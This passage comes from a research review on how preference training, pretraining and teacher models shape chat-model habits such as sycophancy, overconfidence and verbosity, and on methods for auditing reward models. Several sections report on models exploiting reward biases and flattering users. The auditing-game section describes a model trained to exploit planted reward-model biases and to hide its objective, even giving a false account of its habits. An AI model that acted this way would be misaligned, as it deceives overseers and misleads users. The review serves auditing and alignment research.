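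The evidence has gaps. The four datasets, one of them synthetic, were used to train the OpenAssistant reward model and may not have been used for the GPT-3 models in the first test. The counts also don't account for whether the answers were correct. If models hedge more when they are wrong, annotators who care only about accuracy will reject more hedged answers, and the apparent bias against hedging will come at least partly from differences in accuracy. However, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites later work in which reward models often favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct.

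Preference training can also increase hedging even without human annotators. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with DPO on pairs labelled according to a language model's ratings. Across three tests, its use of "seems to" and similar phrases rose 4.1-fold, and its use of "appears to" rose 2.1-fold. The share of answers with at least one hedge also rose. A checkpoint comparison would correctly identify preference training as the source, but if the cause was a preference for hedging in the data, that preference came from a language model's ratings rather than from human annotators.

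### Overconfidence at every stage

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studied only instruction-tuned models, and suggests comparing pretrained, SFT and RLHF checkpoints as a next step in explaining overconfident language. A model can also be overconfident in the probabilities it assigns to its words, whatever its tone. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for these probabilities in *The Alignment Paradox*.

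The researchers asked 22,267 factual questions and counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose words had an average probability of at least 95%. They followed two open models, Tülu 3 and Zephyr, from the base version onwards. Zephyr's developers trained it with DPO on labels from a language model. Tülu 3 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. Lengths in the table are for wrong answers, in tokens.

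| Stage | Tülu 3: confident errors | Tülu 3: length | Zephyr: confident errors | Zephyr: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28% | 2.6 | 0.84% | 3.2 |
| SFT | 1.16% | 3.3 | 0.06% | 12.5 |
| DPO | 2.79% | 3.5 | 2.99% | 40.9 |
| RLVR | 3.83% | 3.2 | – | – |

In Tülu 3, confident errors rose by 3.55 percentage points from the base model to the finished one. DPO added less than half of that, 1.63 points. The rest came from SFT and RLVR, which use no preference pairs. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints might have blamed annotators for the whole rise.

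The measure of confident errors used for Zephyr is misleading because it depends on the average probability of the words in an answer. After SFT, the model began to answer in full sentences, which include ordinary words such as "official" that are hard to predict exactly. These words lowered the average even when the model assigned the fact itself a high probability. As a result, SFT seems to have nearly eliminated confident errors, and DPO seems to have then multiplied them by 50. When Huang and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 80%, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 6.62% against 6.02%. The model's uncertainty about its first word, which doesn't depend on answer length, fell after both SFT and DPO.

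The lengths also measure verbosity at each stage of training. Zephyr's answers to the same short questions became longer under SFT and much longer under DPO, while Tülu 3's hardly changed. Preference training therefore does not always make answers longer, even with the same kind of algorithm. About a third of Zephyr's answers hit the 64-token limit, so the table may understate how much they lengthened.

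The format of the prompt can be mistaken for an effect of training too. Users of a chat model normally reach it through a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. To test its influence, Huang and colleagues also gave instruct models a bare question without the template:

| Model | Base | Instruct, bare question | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
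| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that changes in the models' weights account for most of the increase in confident errors, but their counts support this only weakly. Without the template, about half of the increase remained for Mistral, a third for Qwen and a seventh for Llama. The template's effect may still come from training, since developers fine-tune models on text in that layout. But a researcher who tests the base model with one format and the chat model with another cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the format and how much from the weights. The paper also gives different counts for some of the same models elsewhere, so the exact ratios are not very reliable.

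*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a result similar to the rise under RLVR. It compares how well confidence matched accuracy in small models trained with several reward schemes. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfident models, while schemes that also scored the stated confidence produced well-calibrated ones. Overconfidence can therefore come from the reward design, without any preference data.

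### Leanings inherited from pretraining

A habit that first appears during preference training may still not come from the labels, because a reward model can keep some biases of the language model it started from.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They posed questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work with this method, two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data favoured different answers. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama favoured "Freedom".

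The difference held over a set of 27 positively worded versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The researchers found the same split in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions that had only been pretrained.

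To test the cause, the researchers trained pairs of reward models, one on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early, then stopped changing about a third of the way through training. The researchers found that it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000. An existing pair of reward models showed a large gap even after more than 630,000, but their developers had used a method that deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities.

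This complicates the comparison of checkpoints. Suppose a reward model starts with a bias towards formal language and the labels are neutral about it. RLHF would then make the policy more formal, which is the same change that biased labels would produce. Researchers can separate the two explanations by training reward models from different base models on the same preference pairs. A bias that varies with the base model probably comes from pretraining, while one that appears in all the reward models is more likely to come from the pairs. Christian and colleagues studied one-word answers about values, so it is not yet clear how strongly the same pattern holds for length, hedging or formatting.

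### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

The candidate answers can also pass on a habit that nobody rewarded and that isn't visible in the pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report this in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, having discovered it while comparing checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3.

The study measured sycophancy with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly. After each answer, a simulated user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate was the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer. It rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO and stayed at about that level through RLVR. The jump at DPO would normally suggest that the preference labels favoured agreement.

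However, no human annotators had compared these pairs. For 125,000 of them, the developers assumed that a larger model writes better answers, so they always labelled the answer from Qwen3-32B as chosen and the one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by 23 models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

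Blank and colleagues trained on each of the two large groups separately. The pairs from the two Qwen models produced more sycophancy than the full dataset, while the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less than half of the full dataset's effect. The larger Qwen model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one, which suggested that the trained model was learning the difference between the two.

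The reasoning follows from DPO's scoring rule. If one model C writes every chosen answer and another model R writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = log(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer y. This reward favours anything that C is more likely to write than R, whether or not the developer cares about it. As a rough approximation, the pressure towards sycophancy should then depend on log(s_C / s_R), where s_C and s_R are the teachers' sycophancy rates.

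Blank and colleagues tested the prediction by training 15 students on the same prompts with answers from different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy. With the original two Qwen teachers, the sycophancy rate was 35%. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that the smaller model's answers were always chosen, the rate fell to 0.6%, below the SFT model's 12%.

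Larger teachers also tended to be more sycophantic, so the correlation alone cannot separate the effect of a gap in sycophancy from that of a gap in general ability. But the contrast between answers clearly mattered. Training on the chosen answers alone with SFT raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

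The pairs give almost no sign of the problem. Only 11 conversations in the dataset included a factual correction by the user, and none showed the model giving in to the user. A language model judge classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen answer in only 10.6% of cases. Under the theory of Shapira and colleagues, such labels should discourage sycophancy. Yet the trained model became more sycophantic, in a kind of conversation that the data hardly covered.

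Filtering the data did not work either. Blank and colleagues measured how the model's internal activity differed between the two answers in each pair, then scored the pair by how closely that difference resembled the change DPO had produced on the test questions. The method's creators had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by deleting the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, but deleting 60,000 had little effect on sycophancy. A second method looks for pairs that push a model towards a given behaviour. Under OLMo's usual settings, the 25,000 pairs it selected produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones.

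In a test with random samples, about 75,000 pairs were enough to reach the full level of sycophancy, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the dataset at random and still have the problem. Each pair seems to carry a little of the difference between the teachers, and no small group of bad examples is responsible.

Tülu 3 is a useful comparison because GPT judged all its preference pairs and the answers came from many models. Its official DPO checkpoint was slightly less sycophantic than its SFT checkpoint. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the SFT model's sycophancy. They recommend taking chosen and rejected answers from models that are similarly sycophantic, or from a large pool of models. They studied only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one type of factual question, so the effect may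 differ in larger models or with other forms of flattery.

None of this rules out human annotators as a source of sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined human choices in three datasets, Chatbot Arena, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Chosen answers were somewhat more validating than rejected ones on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The differences were often largest where agreement was appropriate. Human labels may therefore encourage sycophancy in some situations and reward justified agreement in others.

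### Habits recycled from earlier models

A habit may also have come from annotators who worked on a different model. Zephyr's SFT examples, for instance, came from UltraChat, a set of conversations generated with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT's annotators favoured a certain phrase, Zephyr could have learned it at the SFT stage without any preference labels of its own.

Juzek and Ward point out that today's text, including its overused words, will become training data for future models. That makes base models a less reliable baseline. All six base models in the study by Juzek and colleagues appeared in 2024 or 2025, so their pretraining text may have included writing by earlier chatbots. The TPS would then count a word as a product of pretraining even if human feedback had originally made it popular. Comparing base models trained on text from before and after ChatGPT's release could reveal this effect,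 although the text and the models would differ in other ways too.

A habit can have several causes at once, so one comparison will rarely be enough. The table lists what a researcher would expect to see from each cause and how to distinguish that cause from the others.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Comparison that helps separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model already has the habit | Base model against human text on the same prompts |
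| SFT examples | The habit appears or grows before preference training | Base against SFT checkpoint, plus a search of the examples |
| Prompt format | The habit weakens without the chat template | One checkpoint with and without the template |
| Annotators' label bias | The habit grows in preference training, and answers with it win more often than their quality explains | SFT against preference-trained checkpoint, then counterfactual pairs labelled by people |
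| A judge model's taste | As for label bias, but people do not share the preference | Human and model labels for the same pairs |
| Leaning inherited by the reward model | The reward changes with the base model although the pairs stay the same | Reward models trained on identical pairs from different base models |
| Difference between teacher models | The habit grows even if answers that show it do not win more often | The same prompts with answers from different teachers |
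| Reward for correctness alone | The habit grows in a stage without preference pairs | Checkpoints before and after RLVR, then a changed reward |
| Recycled model outputs | The habit is already in the base or SFT model, and in the earlier model whose text it learned from | Base models from before and after ChatGPT, or SFT with and without model-written examples |

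## Testing what the reward model rewards

A comparison of checkpoints may show that a habit arose during preference training without showing whether the reward model rewards the habit itself or something that usually accompanies it. Researchers who have the reward model can test this by comparing its scores for counterfactual pairs, each made up of two versions of an answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. If people judge the same pairs, the researchers also learn whether people prefer the versions that score higher.

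### Why average scores mislead

A simpler check is to calculate the reward gap, the difference in average score between existing answers with the feature and those without it. But the gap doesn't show what the reward model responds to, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos than the positive ones, a reward model that penalises typos and ignores tone will give the negative reviews a lower average score, and the researcher will think it favours a positive tone. Collecting more reviews won't help, because the negative ones will still contain more typos.

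A language model asked to change only the tone of each review tends to change other things too. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever they had asked it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite would therefore mix the effect of tone with the effect of the corrections.

Their solution, which they call RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), is to rewrite every answer twice. The first rewrite changes the feature and the second changes it back. The researcher then ignores the original and compares the two rewrites:

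- If the answer had the feature: effect = r(feature removed, then restored) − r(feature removed)
- If the answer lacked it: effect = r(feature added) − r(feature added, then removed)

Both scores in each line are for rewritten text, so any correction that GPT-4o makes in every rewrite cancels out. The average over all answers estimates how much the feature itself changes the score.

To check RATE, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not affect the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these, which began "It wsa great to see", scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see" and corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored "It" but not the typos, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowers the score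 by two points. RATE instead compares the two rewrites, which gives the right answer, zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate got worse as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a model that lengthens an answer has to add something, perhaps an example, and a model that shortens one may cut something else, such as a caveat.

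On several leading reward models, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller when measured with RATE than when estimated by comparing averages. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of what researchers call length bias may be an artefact of comparing averages. One reward model, designed partly to correct length bias, had also improved less than the averages implied and may have started to penalise complexity.

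### Measuring disagreement with people

A reward model that favours a feature is at fault only if people don't favour it as well. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured both sides in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used RATE to make pairs in which one answer, the amplified one, has more of a feature than the other, the base answer. For N pairs, they define

skew rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[r(amplified) > r(base)]

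miscalibration rate = (1/N) × Σ |1[r(amplified) > r(base)] − 1[most people prefer amplified]|

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The skew rate is how often the reward model favours the amplified answer, and people have a skew rate too. The miscalibration rate is how often the reward model and the human majority choose different answers.

Suppose a reward model favours the amplified answer in six pairs out of ten and most people favour it in three, so the skew rates are 60% and 30%. If the people's three pairs are all among the model's six, the two disagree on three pairs and the miscalibration rate is 30%. If none are, they disagree on nine pairs and the rate is 90%. The model and most people can disagree on many pairs even when their skew rates are identical.

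### Five features and one set of preference data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They studied four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) selected from public datasets for *Skywork-Reward*. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose language models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

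The researchers made 100 pairs of answers for each feature and collected three human judgements per pair. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users of Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Those for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Paid online workers judged the answers for these four features. The questions for vagueness were about research on language processing, so three of the researchers judged those answers. They presumably had expectations about the results, which makes the human judgements on vagueness less independent than the others.

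Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The researchers also calculated how strongly the presence of a feature correlated with winning, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's, so these features tended to attract the reward model and mildly put people off. The averages conceal large differences between the features:

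| Feature | Reward models favoured the amplified answer | People favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs to see what the reward models could have learned from their training data. When only one answer was structured, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. The people who judged the new pairs liked structure even more, and the reward models' preferences differed from theirs on only 12.6% of pairs. It would therefore be broadly right to blame a model's overuse of lists on the annotators' taste. It is less clear that this taste is a flaw, since people preferred the structured version even when the rest of the answer was meant to stay the same.

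The same guess would be wrong for jargon. When jargon was the main difference between two answers, people chose the answer with jargon in only about one pair in five. In the training sample, answers with jargon still beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, plausibly because technical terms usually accompany expertise and annotators preferred the expertise. The apparent mild liking for jargon in the training labels would then be a response artefact. The comparison is not exact, though, because different people judged the two sets of pairs and language models helped to label parts of Skywork.

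The reward models favoured jargon slightly less than half the time. Their fault was that they did not reflect people's dislike of it. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, about what one would expect if the two sets of choices were unrelated.

Vagueness is a better example of a bias in the reward models themselves. They scored the vague answer higher in about 61% of pairs, again disagreeing with people more than half the time. The correlation between vagueness and human choices was about the same in the training sample as on the new pairs, so the labels probably did not favour vague answers. The same was true of length. However, part of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. In the example that Bharadwaj and colleagues published, the specific answer is in ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of short points with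 labels such as "Data Utilization".

The reward models and the people had similar skew rates for sycophancy, but they disagreed on 40.6% of individual pairs. Some of that disagreement is probably noise in the human verdicts, since a reward model can't reliably match a majority that would often change if three other people voted. The researchers scored agreement between people as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a two-to-one vote, so three people tossing coins would average 75%. The actual scores were 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, compared with 80.7% for structure and 85.7% for vagueness.

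The general-purpose judges, by contrast, favoured the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people favoured it in about 50%. A developer who replaced annotators with such a judge could therefore introduce a strong bias towards flattery that these people did not have.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Counterfactual pairs can test only the features that someone has thought of. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *One Bias After Another*. In five strong reward models, they found familiar biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as new ones related to answer order and the styles of particular language models.

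One way to find unsuspected biases is to test every possible answer, which is feasible if the answers are short enough. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten public reward models in the one-word search for "the greatest thing ever" that turned up the split between "Freedom" and "Love". The search covered about 128,000 answers for each model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for each built on Gemma.

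The search also found that one Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" one of the lowest scores in its entire vocabulary, alongside fragments of computer code. Christian and colleagues think such scores arise because words for minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers. If so, annotators may have been right to reject abusive answers, and the reward models wrongly learned to penalise the words in them. The low score therefore may not reflect prejudice among the annotators.

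The researchers compared the reward models with people using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about more than 7,000 people, objects and ideas. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings, while "Human sexual activity" came 45th and 5,913th. Some difference is unsurprising, because the site's visitors are not a representative sample and see pictures with each item. But the average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the visitors, which suggests that the models' rankings have shared causes, such as common base models and training data.

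The reward models also tended to give more common words higher scores. For some models and questions, this held even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. They suspect that the base model's sense of which words are likely had leaked into the reward. Most of the reward models also distinguished more finely between good answers than between bad ones. The researchers suggest this is because developers usually ask annotators which answer is better, not which is worse. In other research, people choosing an option paid more attention to its merits, while people rejecting one paid more attention to its faults. If this explanation is right, the flaw is in the guidelines, and careful annotators could not correct it. The researchers did not test the explanation by asking annotators which answer was worse.

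Scoring every possible string becomes impossible beyond a few words, so Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. Many of the highest-scoring strings it found were ungrammatical and full of emoji. A policy might never write such strings, especially if a penalty keeps it close to its SFT model.

### Letting a language model propose the biases

Longer answers call for another approach. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used language models to propose biases and test them. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward but a strong language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers answers without it. The search has four steps:

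1. A language model reads sampled answers with their scores and suggests features that are more common among the high scorers.
2. A second model rewrites answers with and without each feature, and the reward model and Claude compare the two versions.
3. The program keeps the features on which the reward model and Claude disagree most, and asks for variations on them.
4. After several rounds, rewriters from three companies test the survivors on new prompts, so that the result does not depend on one model's editing habits.

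Wang and colleagues applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models at the time. They first tested seven known formatting features. On a broad mixture of prompts, only bold type raised the score, but on requests for how-to guides, lists raised it too. An auditor who tested only the broad mixture would have missed the bias toward lists.

The full search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates, of which 10 passed a final test on unseen prompts. The strangest finding was that, on questions about politics, the reward model favoured answers with three spaces between words. The search reached this feature by accident. A typo in one sampled answer led the language model to suggest typos as a feature, then repeated words, extra spacing, and finally triple spaces. The reward model penalised the first two and rewarded the last two.

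The reward model also favoured specific invented details, which is more worrying for users. When the prompt asked about a plausible event that had never happened, adding such details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the version with those details would be predicted to win about 92% of the time. Claude preferred it only 16% of the time.

The two biases probably have different origins. Annotators who can't check every fact might well choose a confident, detailed answer, so the second bias could reflect their labels. Annotators are unlikely to have preferred triple spaces. Probably hardly any answers in the training data had them, so the labels did little to determine how the reward model scored them. We can't infer anything about the annotators from a bias of that kind. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, it may not affect the policy either, if the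 policy never writes triple spaces.

When the researchers planted biases in a reward model, the search's first step was best at suggesting them if the feature appeared in a moderate share of the sampled answers. It often missed features that nearly all or nearly none of the answers had. The search also can't find a bias that Claude shares. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly favoured flattery, so a search that relied on one of them would probably have accepted flattery as a sign of quality.

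Suggestions from a language model need this kind of testing because most of them are wrong. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed a language model two answers, told it which one a reward model had scored higher and asked which features were responsible. An explanation passed if adding the feature to the losing answer raised its score and removing it from the winning answer lowered that answer's score. If edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of explanations would pass. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35–38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Smaller models that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests reached 38–48%. Even these specialised models' explanations failed more often than they passed, and someone who reads a few winning answers and guesses at the cause has little reason to expect better.

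OpenAI's ARGO method trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when a judge that follows a rubric makes the same choices as the reward model. The rubrics then give a readable approximation of what the reward model favours. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an automated search for unknown biases in model judges. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) searches during policy training, using a language model to look for flaws that the higher-scoring answers share and the lower-scoring ones lack. This should mostly find biases that the policy has begun to exploit, and leave out curiosities like triple spaces.

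### The auditing game

These searches don't show how many biases they missed. Anthropic avoided that problem by planting biases and asking people to find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and others trained a model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to answers that end with film recommendations. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this.

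The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective. Their methods included searching the data, probing the model's behaviour and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal vectors into features that people can name. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure might be due to access or to skill. It is also unclear whether the weights or the data mattered more to the other teams. Still, the result is discouraging for outsiders, who can usually only exchange messages with a model.

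Later results support this. Marks and others tried two ways of getting the model to reveal its objective through its text alone. The reward-model biases came up in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it continued a third-person description of an AI assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Both rates fell almost to zero after they trained their version to conceal its objective.

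Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that another company had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One of its 20 most active features responded when the model wrote needless decimals, recommended films or urged users to vote, habits that seem to have little in common. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they did not test whether the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

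Asking the model to explain itself was a poor substitute for testing the reward model. Before the concealment training, the open version said that it gave probabilities as both percentages and odds because of biases in reward models, and it cited a University of Oxford study that was part of the invented documents. *AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark for auditing techniques, includes a version of the same story in which researchers had also ruled out bias among the annotators. After the concealment training, the model said instead that it found odds a helpful way to express probabilities. The first answer was closer to the truth, but only because the researchers had given the model the explanation as well as the habit.

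The planted biases did not come from a real reward model. In the open version, a language model classified each answer and rewarded it according to how many biases it exploited. The game therefore tested whether people could find the common purpose behind a set of odd habits, not whether they could trace a habit back to biased labels. It also produced another case of a habit without a matching reward. Sheshadri and colleagues left five of the biases out of the preference pairs, yet DPO made the model exploit those five more often too. The model had learned from the documents what reward models supposedly rewarded, and training on the other biases was enough to make it act on these five.

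## Finding which features predict annotators' choices

Testing a reward model shows what it rewards, but not whether the annotators' labels favoured the same thing. A researcher who has the labels can check them with logistic regression. It estimates how much each feature of an answer changes its chance of winning while holding the other measured features constant:

log-odds that A wins = β₁ × (difference in feature 1) + β₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

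Each difference is A's value minus B's. A positive coefficient β means that annotators tend to choose answers with more of the feature. A coefficient of zero means that the feature adds nothing to the prediction.

Suppose a developer suspects that annotators like lists, and finds 1,000 pairs in which only one answer has a list. The answer with the list wins 56% of these pairs, but only because it is usually the longer one. In 800 pairs it is longer, and it wins 60% of the time. In the other 200 it is shorter, and it wins 40% of the time. These win rates correspond to log-odds of 0.41 and −0.41, and the only coefficients that fit both are 0.41 for being longer and 0 for having a list.

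The method works only for features that someone has measured. If the longer answers are also more accurate and nobody has measured accuracy, the method will attribute the effect of accuracy to length.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used such a regression to check whether annotators had encouraged sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which answer was more truthful, more concise, more in line with the user's stated beliefs and so on. This produced 23 features, each scored +1, 0 or −1. They then estimated all the coefficients together, using a prior that pulls weak effects towards zero.

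The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices on pairs held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was correct on about 72%. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs had one of the largest effects, although truthfulness also helped. When the researchers left out a sixth of the data, or hid one feature at a time, agreement still had one of the largest effects, but an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger one.

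The link between these labels and model behaviour was less clear. Some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, whose reward model was trained partly on this data, but best-of-N selection with the same reward model made two forms less common. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues treat annotators' preferences as one cause among several.

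A single coefficient for agreement also mixes cases where the user is right with cases where the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the study of human choices in three datasets, separates them. A language model graded the user's claims and how much each answer agreed with them. The table shows how often the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

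| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, agreement helped much more with valid factual claims than with invalid moral ones. So part of the effect found in 2023 may have been justified agreement, although including truthfulness as a separate feature should have removed some of that. On Chatbot Arena, agreement helped most in the row where it was least appropriate. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who judge answers to their own prompts reward agreement with their own mistakes. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and these margins do not control for length or quality.

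### Style control on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, the voting site now known as LMArena, ranks models with a Bradley-Terry regression that gives each model one coefficient, its strength. In August 2024 its operators added coefficients for style, as they explain in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024):

log-odds that A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + Σ γ × (style difference)

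The style features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in Markdown, the markup that chat models use for formatting. For each feature, the operators compute the difference as (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the two answers' values, and then put the differences on a common scale. Before scaling, an extra 20 tokens therefore produces a difference of 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520.

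| Style features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models are equally strong, the length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one unit ahead in length should win about 56% of votes. An answer one unit ahead in lists should win less than 51%, because the coefficient for lists is only 0.031. That coefficient was 0.111 before the regression included length, so most of voters' apparent preference for lists was associated with length, much as in the invented example.

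The models' own coefficients also changed, moving GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. LMSYS warns against treating the new ranking as a measure of substance alone. For example, explaining each step of a reasoning problem can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression would then attribute some of the improvement to style.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the features used to predict votes. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral tone −0.026, while emoji had a coefficient of −0.004, practically zero. Tone and length predicted votes better than emoji did, though someone who saw a cheerful, emoji-heavy model do well on the site might have credited the emoji.

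Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants rudeness. A coefficient averages over prompts, so answers with a feature that most users dislike can still win when a user has asked for that feature.

### Letting the answers supply the features

Regression on named features can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to measure. The method that Movva and colleagues introduced in *What's In My Human Feedback?* finds the features first and looks at the labels afterwards:

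1. An embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning. The researchers subtract the numbers for answer B from those for answer A.
2. A sparse autoencoder reduces this difference to 32 features, of which only about four are active for a given pair.
3. A language model, GPT-5, reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers.
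4. A logistic regression estimates how well each feature predicts the annotators' choices, holding the difference in length constant.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. Here the encoder turns the 1,536 differences into 32 numbers and sets most of them to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original differences from the few that remain, and training reduces its errors. Because the network can use so few numbers for each pair, it does best if each number stands for a contrast that recurs across many pairs, such as a list against a plain paragraph. The sign of the number shows which answer has more of the feature. (Other researchers apply the same technique to a reward model's own activations, as in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025).)

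Thirty-two features are very few for a sparse autoencoder, but using more did not predict the labels any better. It did produce finer distinctions. On Community Alignment, 128 features yielded 72 distinct, describable contrasts, compared with 24 from the standard 32.

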